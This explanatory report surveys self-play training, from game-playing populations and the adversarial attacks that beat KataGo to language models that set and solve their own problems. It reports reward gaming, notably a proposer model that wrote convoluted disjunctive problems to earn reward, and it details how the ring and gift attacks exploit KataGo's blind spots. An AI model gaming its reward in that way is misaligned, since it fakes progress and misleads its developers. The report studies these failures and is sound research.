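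A large population also gives a new agent fewer practice games against each opponent. Liu and colleagues therefore capped the number of stored strategies and estimated the scores from games already played during training. When the store is full, their method removes the least-used member of the lowest Nash cluster. It doesn't use the simpler rule of removing the strategy with the worst average score, because that strategy might be the only good response to a dominant one.

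In a small version of poker, the capped population was less exploitable than an unlimited one, and removing strategies at random made the population more exploitable. A cap of 30 worked well in the games tested. A smaller cap can exclude important strategies, while a larger one again spreads training too thin.

Populations can also grow in unhelpful directions, because a new agent can excel against the current training mixture and still do little to protect the population from opponents it has never met. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied versions of PSRO whose rule for choosing the training mixture uses only results among stored agents. They proved that, for any such rule and any number N, there is a game with N strategies in which PSRO either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first.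 In some of these games, a rule that used the results for the whole game would need only a few additions.

Global PSRO trains several candidates against different mixtures of opponents. It then estimates how exploitable the population would be with each candidate added, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate. In a test on a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes, the population's exploitability was 0.046 after 154 million steps of play, compared with 0.193 for standard PSRO.

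They also tested a method that gives new agents a bonus for behaving differently from stored ones, combined with four rules for choosing the training mixture. After 19 million steps, average exploitability was higher with the bonus than without it under all four rules, but by the end it was lower under three of them. The best of these results, 0.149, was still more than three times Global PSRO's. A bonus for difference seems to help eventually, but it works much less well than checking what each new agent adds.

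### Strategies written by language models

In several recent systems, the agents are programs written by a language model. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, kept the PSRO loop but had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each best response as code. They tested the agents in rock-paper-scissors matches of 1,000 throws against 43 hand-written programs, many with patterns a good player can exploit. PSRO with neural networks lost by 109 points on average and by 423 to its toughest opponent. The Gemini version with the best overall score won by 160 on average and lost by 38 to its toughest opponent.

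Since the outer loop was the same, most of this difference probably came from what Gemini already knew about strategy. A smaller language model that had no training on the game and only predicted the opponent's next throw won by even more on average, 193 points. But its worst loss was larger, at 67 points, so the population seems to have helped mainly by making play harder to exploit.

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) tested diversity more directly in *Foundation Model Self-Play*. In their game, Car Tag, a fast pursuer with a wide turning circle chases a slower but nimbler evader. GPT-4o wrote 250 programs for each side under each of three methods. The first kept one program per side and tried to improve it. The second collected anything new, however badly it played. The third, Quality-Diversity Self-Play, also collected new kinds of program, but if a program resembled a stored one, it kept only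 the better of the two.

In Car Tag, the method that collected strategies only for their novelty covered a wide range but had trouble producing good evaders. Quality-Diversity Self-Play scored highest on a combined measure of range and quality. However, when the best programs from each method played each other, the differences were not statistically significant, and the method without a population produced the highest-rated evader. Even a control in which GPT-4o never saw any results produced strong pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good pursuit methods from textbooks and public code. If so, Car Tag was too familiar to be a good test of whether diversity helps. In a second game, where the goal was to extract a secret password, all three methods did much better than the control.

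In Core War, a game less familiar to the model, programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly edited programs to produce a new champion each round. Training against all the earlier champions, instead of only the latest, reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors loops by 77 per cent.

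The champions also got better against human-written programs they had not faced in training. Programs evolved against a single opponent beat or tied 28 per cent of human programs on average, while one of the strongest programs from the full method did so against 85 per cent.

Diversity also helped within each round. The search sorted programs into categories by how many processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best program in each. This preserved weak but unusual programs that might lead to strong ones. When Kumar and colleagues put all the programs into a single category, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

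### The edge of the game

Each Digital Red Queen run started from a different program, but across the 96 runs, the champions' results against human programs became more alike as the rounds went on. Their source code stayed as varied as before, so that variety had less and less effect on results. The runs were approaching a common way of playing Core War well, though the convergence was weak, and the fitted trend suggests that completing it would take an exponential number of rounds. Behaviour also changed more slowly within each run, partly because each new champion made up a smaller share of the opponents.

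A population can find counter-strategies that a single agent playing itself would miss or forget, but these are all strategies for the same game. Once PSRO reaches the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, the game still has only three moves, however many agents are added. With rectified training, agents can keep improving past that point, but only at exploiting opponents' mistakes. AlphaStar's main agents likewise earned reward for fixing weaknesses that the exploiters found in their StarCraft play, and nothing in the league rewarded skills that were useless in StarCraft.

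The league therefore improves the players within one domain, but not the method that trains them. DeepMind's researchers chose the league's three roles, the mix of opponents and the rules for resetting exploiters, and training changed none of these. Some later systems keep a similar archive of agents, but these agents rewrite their own code, so the search can also change part of the training method.

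## Why does self-play level off in games?

Training can stall because players cycle through the same strategies, but self-play also levels off in games where that hardly happens. A player that already makes perfect moves cannot improve, even with more compute. A network may stop well short of perfect play because its size or training compute limits it, and more compute helps in that case. Some kinds of position may never come up in training, so a program keeps misplaying them however strong it gets elsewhere, and more compute has done surprisingly little to fix this.

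### Perfect play

Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in full-sized Go, so Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used Hex instead. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces, and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them during training, and rated the versions by having them play one another. He set MoHex's rating at zero, so a version's negative rating measured how far it was from perfect play.

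On every board, the best rating for a given amount of training compute started flat at the level of random play, rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and then leveled off at zero. At that rating, the best agents broke even with MoHex, and further training could not improve them. On the 9 × 9 board, an agent trained on one consumer graphics card came within 50 Elo points of perfect play in just under three hours.

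Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. If that held up to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play in Hex would take about 280 million (7^10) times as much compute as on the 9 × 9 board, or nearly 100,000 years on the same card. This is a very rough extrapolation, because Jones tested nothing larger than 9 × 9 and Go is a different game. Still, it suggests that programs stop improving in small games because they reach perfect play, and that this is unlikely to have stopped any program in full-sized Go.

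An agent can also break even with a perfect player in matches without finding the best move in every position. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compared AlphaZero-style agents with exact solvers move by move. In Connect Four, the agent chose a best move 78.5 per cent of the time and made at least one error in each of its 60 games. Some of these errors may only have delayed a win, since the solver ranks quicker wins higher, but in a sample game the agent also threw away winning positions.

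Kong and colleagues found a bigger gap in Chomp, where players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. On square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins, the agent's sample games were perfect. On a 10 × 11 board, it matched the solver on only 47 per cent of moves. When they added the solver's answers to the training targets without changing the self-play or search, all 60 games on that board were free of errors. The network was therefore capable of much better play than it had learned through self-play alone. This means that when a program stops improving, that is poor evidence that it is playing as well as the game allows.

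The evidence for 9 × 9 Go is more indirect. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, has generated large books of openings for that board. According to *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), most lines that it had rated as draws stayed draws in the latest edition, while its evaluations of inferior moves shifted closer to a certain win or a certain loss. A program nearing perfect play would produce this pattern. But some evaluations changed a lot, and all of them come from KataGo itself rather than from an independent check.

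### Network size and compute

AlphaGo Zero improved very fast at first. According to Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*, it played at the level of a human amateur after three hours, used tactics typical of professionals within 20 hours, and by the third day matched the version that beat Lee Sedol. It took until day 21 to match AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie.

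DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. The first run took three days and produced a player that beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The second run used a network roughly twice as deep and lasted 40 days and about 30 million games. Silver and colleagues report that the resulting player beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

AlphaGo Zero's progress slowed as training went on. It reached the level of the Lee Sedol version, an Elo rating of 3,739, at about day 3 and that of Master, about 4,800, at about day 21. It finished at 5,185 on day 40. It therefore gained about 1,100 points between days 3 and 21, and fewer than 400 in the next 19 days. But day 21 is seven times as far into the run as day 3, while day 40 is only about twice as far as day 21, so both stretches work out at roughly 1,300 points for each tenfold increase in training time. The milestones are approximate and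 two stretches of one run can't establish a law, but the slowdown looks more like steady logarithmic growth than a hard limit. DeepMind stopped the run at 40 days, so nobody knows how much higher the rating would have gone.

Jones's gain of 500 points per tenfold increase in compute follows the same kind of curve. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found this curve again in Connect Four and Pentago, and showed that strength also rises predictably with network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such laws let researchers predict which network size will give the strongest player for a given amount of compute. A network that is too small stops improving early, however long it trains.

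Jones also found that compute used for training can replace compute used for search during play. An agent trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same rating.

People can raise this kind of plateau by redesigning the learner. In August 2026 KataGo's developers released a network based on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that it plays significantly better at essentially the same speed. This gain came from human engineers, as did the gain from AlphaGo Zero's network changes.

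### Why steady Elo gains are not acceleration

Suppose a program gains 500 points for each tenfold increase in compute and runs on fixed hardware. It gains 500 points between day 1 and day 10, another 500 by day 100, and another 500 by day 1,000, so its progress keeps slowing over time. Researchers usually plot these gains with compute on a logarithmic axis, which produces a straight line and can easily give the impression of unstoppable progress.

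Elo is a logarithmic scale, but self-play also slows down when strength is measured by the odds of winning. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Jones's slope of 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute therefore makes strength proportional to compute to the power 500/400, or 1.25, so ten times the compute improves the odds against a fixed opponent about 18-fold. Each doubling of strength requires total compute to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), about 1.74, so on fixed hardware each doubling takes about 1.74 times as long as the one before. In exponential growth the doubling time would stay constant, and in an intelligence explosion it would keep getting shorter.

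Jones mentions a toy model that behaves much the same way. Each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice its opponent's compute wins two-thirds of the time, close to what he measured in Hex. The highest number drawn so far keeps rising, but the higher it gets, the more draws it takes to beat. He offers the resemblance only as a suggestive coincidence.

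These curves already include the feedback in the player loop, and ratings still grow only logarithmically with compute. A Hex player that is 500 points stronger doesn't supply more chips or a better learning rule, so the next 500 points take ten times as much compute as the last 500. Ratings can rise linearly over time if compute grows exponentially, but that growth comes from people buying hardware.

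### Positions that self-play never reaches

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, cannot be captured. In 2022 Tony Wang and colleagues found that the Go program KataGo badly misjudges groups that form a closed ring.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attack that starts with a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game and lowers that estimate only when it is too late to save the ring, often one move before losing it.

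The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which already makes KataGo far stronger than the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each at the last point where it could still have won, and gave it a billion simulations for each. It chose a losing move in all five.

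The attacker is a poor Go player. After more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, it was ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level. A member of the team who was new to Go also beat it. Training it took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The human expert who copied its strategy won even after giving a top-ranked KataGo bot nine free stones at the start.

KataGo had played itself for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single data-centre graphics processor without learning to avoid this. The likely reason is that the same network plays both sides. If it wrongly rates a ring as safe, the owner doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The ring survives, which seems to confirm the mistake. Reaching such positions also takes moves that would lose against a competent opponent, so a network trained to win will rarely try them. Wang's team instead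 trained their attacker only against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own side's moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Its training rewarded beating that one player, whether or not it played good Go.

Missing experience would matter less if the network had learned a rule that also covered rings. According to *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, thinks the network learned to count a group's adjacent empty points in a way that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. A comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* gives a similar explanation for eyes. If the network passes a partial count from stone to stone, the count can travel all the way round a ring and include the same eye twice. The group then appears to have two eyes, and groups with two eyes were safe in nearly all the training games.

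### Attempts to close the gap

The obvious remedy is to add the missing positions to training. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with a ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker almost stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested this defence and two others against new attackers.

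| Defence | Attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
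| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack, which doesn't use rings, gets KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This happens in a spot where the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from taking a stone back. Finding the attack took 6 per cent of the compute used to train the defender.

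For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker to beat the current defender and training the defender to beat that attacker. After nine rounds, the defender beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's compute, still found another version of the ring attack. This version rarely worked once the defender searched more deeply, so the defence did make attacks harder.

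The third defence tested whether the type of network was to blame. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might well fail to follow a ring all the way round. Tseng's team therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top professionals but was still vulnerable to the ring attack. That leaves self-play as a likely cause, as they suggest, but every program they tested used both self-play and a neural network, so the result doesn't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

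Limited coverage explains only part of the problem. Networks trained on many ring positions learned to handle those shapes but still failed on slightly different ones. Novice players can learn the defence from a short explanation. Wu, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, says the network applies too little of what it has learned about ordinary fights between large groups to fights that involve rings. Self-play relies on this kind of generalisation because it can visit only a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

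Both teams suggest training against a population, as in PSRO or AlphaStar's league, but neither tried it. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so a way of finding weaknesses with less compute would help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which collects a varied set of situations that a program handles badly and doesn't require training an attacker.

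Starting games from more varied positions does seem to improve ordinary strength. KataGo's developers retrained a network for several months on 9 × 9 games that began from many different positions, and KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net* describes the result as much stronger on that board than the main networks. Some of the gain must come from specialising in one board size. The 2026 transformer network misreads complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei, but the earlier transformer's losses are a reason to doubt that the new design alone will fix the problem with rings.

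### What an Elo rating leaves out

A program's rating in self-play usually comes from games against its own earlier versions and close relatives. If they all misjudge rings in the same way, none of them will exploit the mistake, so it won't lower their ratings. The rating can keep rising while the weakness remains. KataGo's May 2024 network was stronger than its December 2023 network. At 65,536 simulations per move, the December network lost 27 per cent of its games to the best ring attacker available at the time, as *Beyond the Board* reports, and the May network lost more than half of its games to the next attacker.

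Adding the attacker to the pool wouldn't fix the rating, because Elo can't represent a cycle. The attacker's 97 per cent win rate against KataGo implies that it is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, but its losses to novices imply that it is thousands of points weaker. One such opponent among a hundred would also barely change KataGo's average result.

Testing against outside opponents helps somewhat. Neumann and Gros recalculated their AlphaZero agents' ratings using only games that involved a separate solver program, and strength grew with network size at almost the same rate. Their scaling law was therefore probably not an artefact of rating the agents against one another. But a solver that simply plays well does not search for its opponent's weaknesses. Even the nine-round defender would have looked secure if tested only against the eight earlier attackers.

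### Superhuman play before any ceiling

Someone who expects rapid AI progress could reply that these plateaus are not very reassuring, because a plateau may arrive far too late to matter. AlphaGo Zero passed the best humans within days, long before it reached any limit of the game. The plateaus also didn't involve general ability. A Go network has no skills outside Go that could level off, so a flat Elo curve is not evidence of how far a more general system could go.

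The reply is right about the ceiling, because nothing in the game or the learning method made progress slow down near human level. Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo Zero depends only on that. But Hanson's argument about single games implies that a steep curve in Go is no better evidence about general ability than a flat one. KataGo is also superhuman only on average. It can still do worse than an amateur at judging whether a ring of stones is safe.

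KataGo's lead over people in ordinary play is large but measurable. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match with a two-stone advantage in each game. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99 per cent. Shin had five hours for the game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. He avoided complicated fights, protected his lead and won by 11.5 points. KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap.

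## What happens when language models set their own problems?

A Go program can practise against a copy of itself. A language model learning mathematics or programming has no opponent, so researchers have it act as both a proposer, which writes problems, and a solver, which attempts them. A verifier, which may be an ordinary program, judges the answers. Training rewards the solver for correct answers and the proposer for problems of suitable difficulty, so the proposer has to write harder problems as the solver improves.

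*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in principle limits how far a model can improve by setting and solving its own problems. In practice, many systems improved for a few rounds and then levelled off or got worse. Researchers have since found several separate causes and fixed some of them.

### Problems of the right difficulty

In the most common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the solver attempts each problem several times. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and the others less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the scores are all equal and the solver learns nothing from that problem. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), where p is the solve rate. The variance is zero when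 p is 0 or 1, and largest when the solver succeeds half the time.

The proposer therefore earns nothing for problems that are trivial or impossible. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, reward it with 1 − 2|p − ½|, which peaks at a solve rate of one half. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use 1 − p, but give no reward if p is 0 or 1. With eight attempts per problem, the formulas work out like this:

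| Successes in eight attempts | Variance of the scores | Reward in R-Zero | Reward in Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues say that their formula favours moderate difficulty, but it gives the highest reward for problems that the solver can barely solve. This seems to matter little. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports that replacing Absolute Zero's formula with R-Zero's lowered final accuracy by 2 per cent.

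Both formulas have a more serious weakness. A solver may fail half the time because it hasn't mastered an idea the problem requires, or because the problem is ambiguous or tediously complicated. The proposer gets the same reward in each case because the solve rate is the same.

### Checking answers by running code

In Absolute Zero, a single model both proposes and solves the problems, which are all about short Python programs. Each problem leaves out the program, its input or its output, and the model has to supply the missing part. Suppose a program doubles every number in a list and reverses the order, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 6, 4, 2. The model might have to predict the output, find an input that gives this output, or write the program from a few examples of inputs and outputs.

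The proposer writes a program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the proposer doesn't have to work out the answer to its own problem. The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs on two runs. If the solver has to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts. If it has to write a program, the interpreter tests the program on examples withheld from the solver.

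Valid problems go into a store, and each prompt to the proposer includes a few of them and an instruction to write something different. The store started with one program, which returned its input.

Zhao and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from Alibaba. The version with 7 billion parameters (7B) raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4 per cent. It scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model, although the models it was compared with had trained on thousands of problems selected by people. Most of the gain came in mathematics, which was not part of this training. Larger models gained more: 5.7 points for 3B, 10.2 for 7B and 13.2 for 14B. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training, and the model had already learned from a vast amount of human code and text.

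### Checking answers by majority vote

R-Zero trains a proposer and a solver on mathematics questions in ordinary language, without a code interpreter to check the answers. The two start as copies of one model and train in turn. In each round, the proposer writes 8,000 questions and the solver answers each one ten times. The system treats the most common answer as correct and keeps a question for training if between three and seven of the ten answers match that answer. Over three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.1.

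A majority vote measures only agreement, though. Suppose the solver answers a question ten times, giving 12 six times and 15 four times. The system labels 12 as correct, so if the right answer is 15, training makes the solver less likely to give it. KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones probably has a similar cause. A Python interpreter, by contrast, doesn't share the model's misconceptions.

Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers to 200 questions from each round against those of GPT-4o, a stronger model, which they assumed was always right. The share of majority answers judged correct fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 69 in the second and 63 in the third. The questions were also getting harder. The solver from the first round answered 59 per cent of first-round questions correctly, but only 47 per cent of third-round questions.

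R-Zero's reward probably makes the labels worse, because it favours questions that the solver answers inconsistently, where a vote is least reliable. R-Zero removes some of the worst cases by excluding questions with fewer than three matching answers. Without this filter, the average mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4.

The 4B model's score fell to 46.5 in the fourth round. A 0.6B model had started to decline after the first round. Huang and colleagues concluded that a larger model delays the decline but does not prevent it, and they suggested that the worsening labels might be the bottleneck.

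### Problems that only look different

Wrong labels cannot be the whole explanation, because a later system, *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), kept the majority vote and avoided the decline. When Li, He and colleagues ran R-Zero for five rounds, the 4B model's score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to where it had started. An 8B model's score fell less, from 54.7 to 53.1.

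Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero penalises the proposer for writing similarly worded questions, but only within the same batch. The proposer can therefore reuse questions from earlier rounds, or keep the mathematics and change the story, for instance by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. When GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71 to 84 per cent, even though a falling penalty during training suggested growing variety.

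R-Diverse closes both gaps. For each question, another language model writes a short program that would solve it, with neutral variables in place of the chickens or cars. The system compares these programs instead of the questions' wording. It stores questions from all rounds and penalises a new question both for closely resembling any one of them and for resembling the collection as a whole. It also retrains the solver on some old questions so that it can still answer them.

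With these changes, the 4B model kept improving for all five rounds and reached a score of 52.6. Removing the memory lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the comparison of programs lowered it by 2.1. Game-playing populations similarly need a store of old agents and differences between agents that affect results.

R-Diverse only partly fixes the problem. GPT-4o still judged 53 per cent of its questions to be repeats at the end, down from 59. The 4B model gained 8.1 points in the first three rounds but only 1.9 in the next two, so it may have been levelling off more slowly.

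### Gaming the proposer's reward

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the language Lean, which avoids the problem of wrong labels. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, relies on this. When it faces a hard problem, a Gemini language model writes variants of it. AlphaProof trains by trying to prove these variants, with Lean checking the proofs, to work up to the original problem. The Gemini model does not change during this process.

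Bailey and colleagues wanted to know what happens if the proposer learns too, and if training goes on for much longer than in earlier studies. They collected 3,323 Lean problems, ranging from school to undergraduate level, that other provers had found hard. GPT-5 mini had first removed problems that it judged impossible because of errors in their translation into Lean. The aim was to solve as many of these targets as possible. One model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, supplied the proposer, the solver and a third role, the guide. They call the method Self-Guided Self-Play. Each round works as follows:

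1. For every target that is still unsolved, the proposer reads the target and writes a simpler problem that might help with it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The guide rates each new problem from 0 to 8. It gives up to five points for relevance to the target, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions. If the conclusion is very complicated, the whole rating is zero.
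4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solved at most half the time. The proposer's reward is 1 − p multiplied by the guide's rating. It gets nothing if the solver never succeeded or if the problem was among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch.

Suppose the solver proves a new problem in two of its eight attempts, so its solve rate p is 0.25 and 1 − p is 0.75. If the guide gives four points for relevance, one for simplicity and one for having no unnecessary assumptions, the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. An equally difficult problem with a convoluted conclusion gets a reward of zero.

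Bailey and colleagues compared this with simpler versions. They estimated where each would level off by fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of targets it had solved so far.

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the targets alone | Baseline |
| Proposer learns, but never sees the targets and has no guide | No better than the baseline |
| Proposer sees the targets but does not learn, as in AlphaProof | Better than the baseline, but the supply of useful problems shrinks |
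| Proposer sees the targets and learns, without a guide | Better still, with an estimated ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full method with the guide | Best throughout, with an estimated ceiling of 67.1% |

Without the guide, the proposer learned to earn reward without producing useful problems. After about four million attempts by the solver, it began producing many more problems that the solver could sometimes prove, but these did not help with the targets. More than 80 per cent of the proposer's problems had disjunctive conclusions, of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the targets. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. These problems were awkward enough that their solve rate earned the proposer reward, but the solver learned little of use from them. With the guide, the problems stayed close to the targets in length and form.

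The full method took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the estimated ceiling of reinforcement learning alone, and its own estimated ceiling was 7 per cent higher. It also solved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 targets that reinforcement learning alone never solved. These gains came steadily throughout the run, including on the hardest targets.

After 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more targets than the 671B version of the same model solved when given four attempts at each (pass@4). By then the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each target and trained on its successes, while the large one had no such practice. The result shows that long self-play can make up for a huge difference in size on a particular set of problems, but it does not make the small model better than the large one at mathematics in general.

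The guide's contribution was also modest, raising the estimated ceiling by 1.6 points, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1. The benefit is probably real, since the guided version was ahead throughout. But showing the proposer the unsolved targets mattered more, because training it without them achieved nothing.

### Outputs lose their variety

Even with good problems, a solver can stop learning because it keeps giving the same answers. Researchers measure the variety of a model's outputs by their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next piece of text. If a model has four equally likely continuations, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the entropy is 0.17. Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it keeps raising the probability of whatever has already worked.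 When entropy falls so far that the model stops exploring, researchers call it entropy collapse.

Chae and colleagues found that entropy fell during Absolute Zero training in both the 3B and the 7B model. It stayed higher when they stopped training the proposer, probably because the proposer and solver are the same network, and training either role pushes it toward what has worked. They also found that the original model caught up with the trained one when both had many attempts at each problem. Much of the gain may therefore have come from producing good answers more reliably rather than finding new ones.

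Entropy collapse is especially harmful in self-play because it also stops the proposer from learning. Once the solver's eight attempts at a problem are nearly identical, they tend to succeed or fail together. Solve rates then cluster at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward and has no way to tell which problems would be more useful. This happened when Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with CISPO, a relative of GRPO. The proposer failed to learn, and self-play did no better than CISPO without a proposer. The rule they eventually chose, which ignores problems the solver gets right more than half the time, kept entropy stable.

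A solver can also collapse without a proposer. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on a fixed set of competitive programming tasks with an automatic grader. The share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 25 to 81 per cent within 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. Lin ran this long experiment only once, but shorter runs showed the same rise and fall with several random seeds and with a 3B model. According to Lin, training first sharpens useful skills and then narrows the model to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn reward.

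In chains of ten short runs, the 7B model ended with an average success rate of 11.8 per cent under the original training rule. Stopping each run soon after its expected peak raised this to 22.2 per cent, and switching to GRPO raised it to 20.7. But with GRPO, scores still fell about 17 points from their peak within a typical run. Neither a bad proposer nor a wrong majority vote can explain the fall, because the tasks were fixed and the grader ran the code, so some of the trouble in language-model self-play evidently comes from reinforcement learning itself.

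### Whether larger models level off later

Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2026) used self-play in *Tool-R0* to teach models to call software tools, such as a flight-booking function that needs the right dates and number of passengers. When they extended training to five rounds, their smaller models peaked at around the third, but a 3B model was still improving at the end. R-Zero showed a similar pattern. In Absolute Zero, the 3B model levelled off on the kinds of task it practised, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving.

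Models that level off later do not always gain more. After three rounds of Tool-R0, a 1.5B model had gone from 24.9 to 47.8 per cent, while the 3B model had gone from 44.0 to 48.5. The larger model gained less because it started much closer to the score that both roughly reached. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, the larger models gained more. Larger models seem to keep improving for longer in all three systems, but size has no consistent effect on the total gain.

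Five rounds is also a short test. R-Zero's 4B model improved for three rounds before its performance fell, so a three-round test would have missed the decline. The models in these experiments had at most 14B parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, where the plateau could come much later or take a different form.

### Which plateaus remain

Repetition and gaming arose because the proposer's reward left out qualities the designers wanted, such as new solution methods or clear conclusions. Adding those qualities to the reward kept R-Diverse improving for five rounds and Self-Guided Self-Play for 200. A different reward might have other loopholes, but there is little reason to think these two failures are inherent in self-play.

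Unreliable verdicts are harder to fix when no program can check the answers. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, replace the majority vote with a judge, a model that scores answers, and train it alongside the proposer and solver. A judge that never learns sets a ceiling, because once the solver's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect, its scores carry no further information. Training a judge on its own scores would reinforce its biases, so Chu and colleagues use pairs of answers whose order they can infer from how the system produced them:

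- The solver's answer should be better than the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver has trained to answer well.
- An answer that combines solutions to several smaller questions should be better than one that the solver wrote in a single attempt.

J-Zero kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier systems in the comparison declined after two. The training of its judge relies on two assumptions that hold only on average, so the judge also learns from cases where they fail. The method improves on a fixed judge, but its judge is still less dependable than Lean or a Python interpreter.

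On long tasks, a solver that completes most of the steps but fails at the end scores zero, the same as one that completes none. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores the environment, then writes a task based on what it did there. The states it passed through become checkpoints, and the solver earns partial credit for reaching them. This leaves fewer tasks on which every attempt scores the same.

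Self-Guided Self-Play has an exact verifier, a guide against gaming and a training rule that preserves variety, but its solve rate still levels off. Extrapolating the curve gives a ceiling of 67.1 per cent, which would leave about 1,090 of the 3,323 targets unsolved however long training continued. Some of those targets may be impossible because of translation errors that GPT-5 mini missed. Still, fixing the known faults raised the plateau without removing it. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the hardest targets need a guide that also learns, because what makes a useful stepping stone will change as the solver improves. Another possibility is that the loop runs out of new things to learn. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), further training after that point amounts to a model copying itself.

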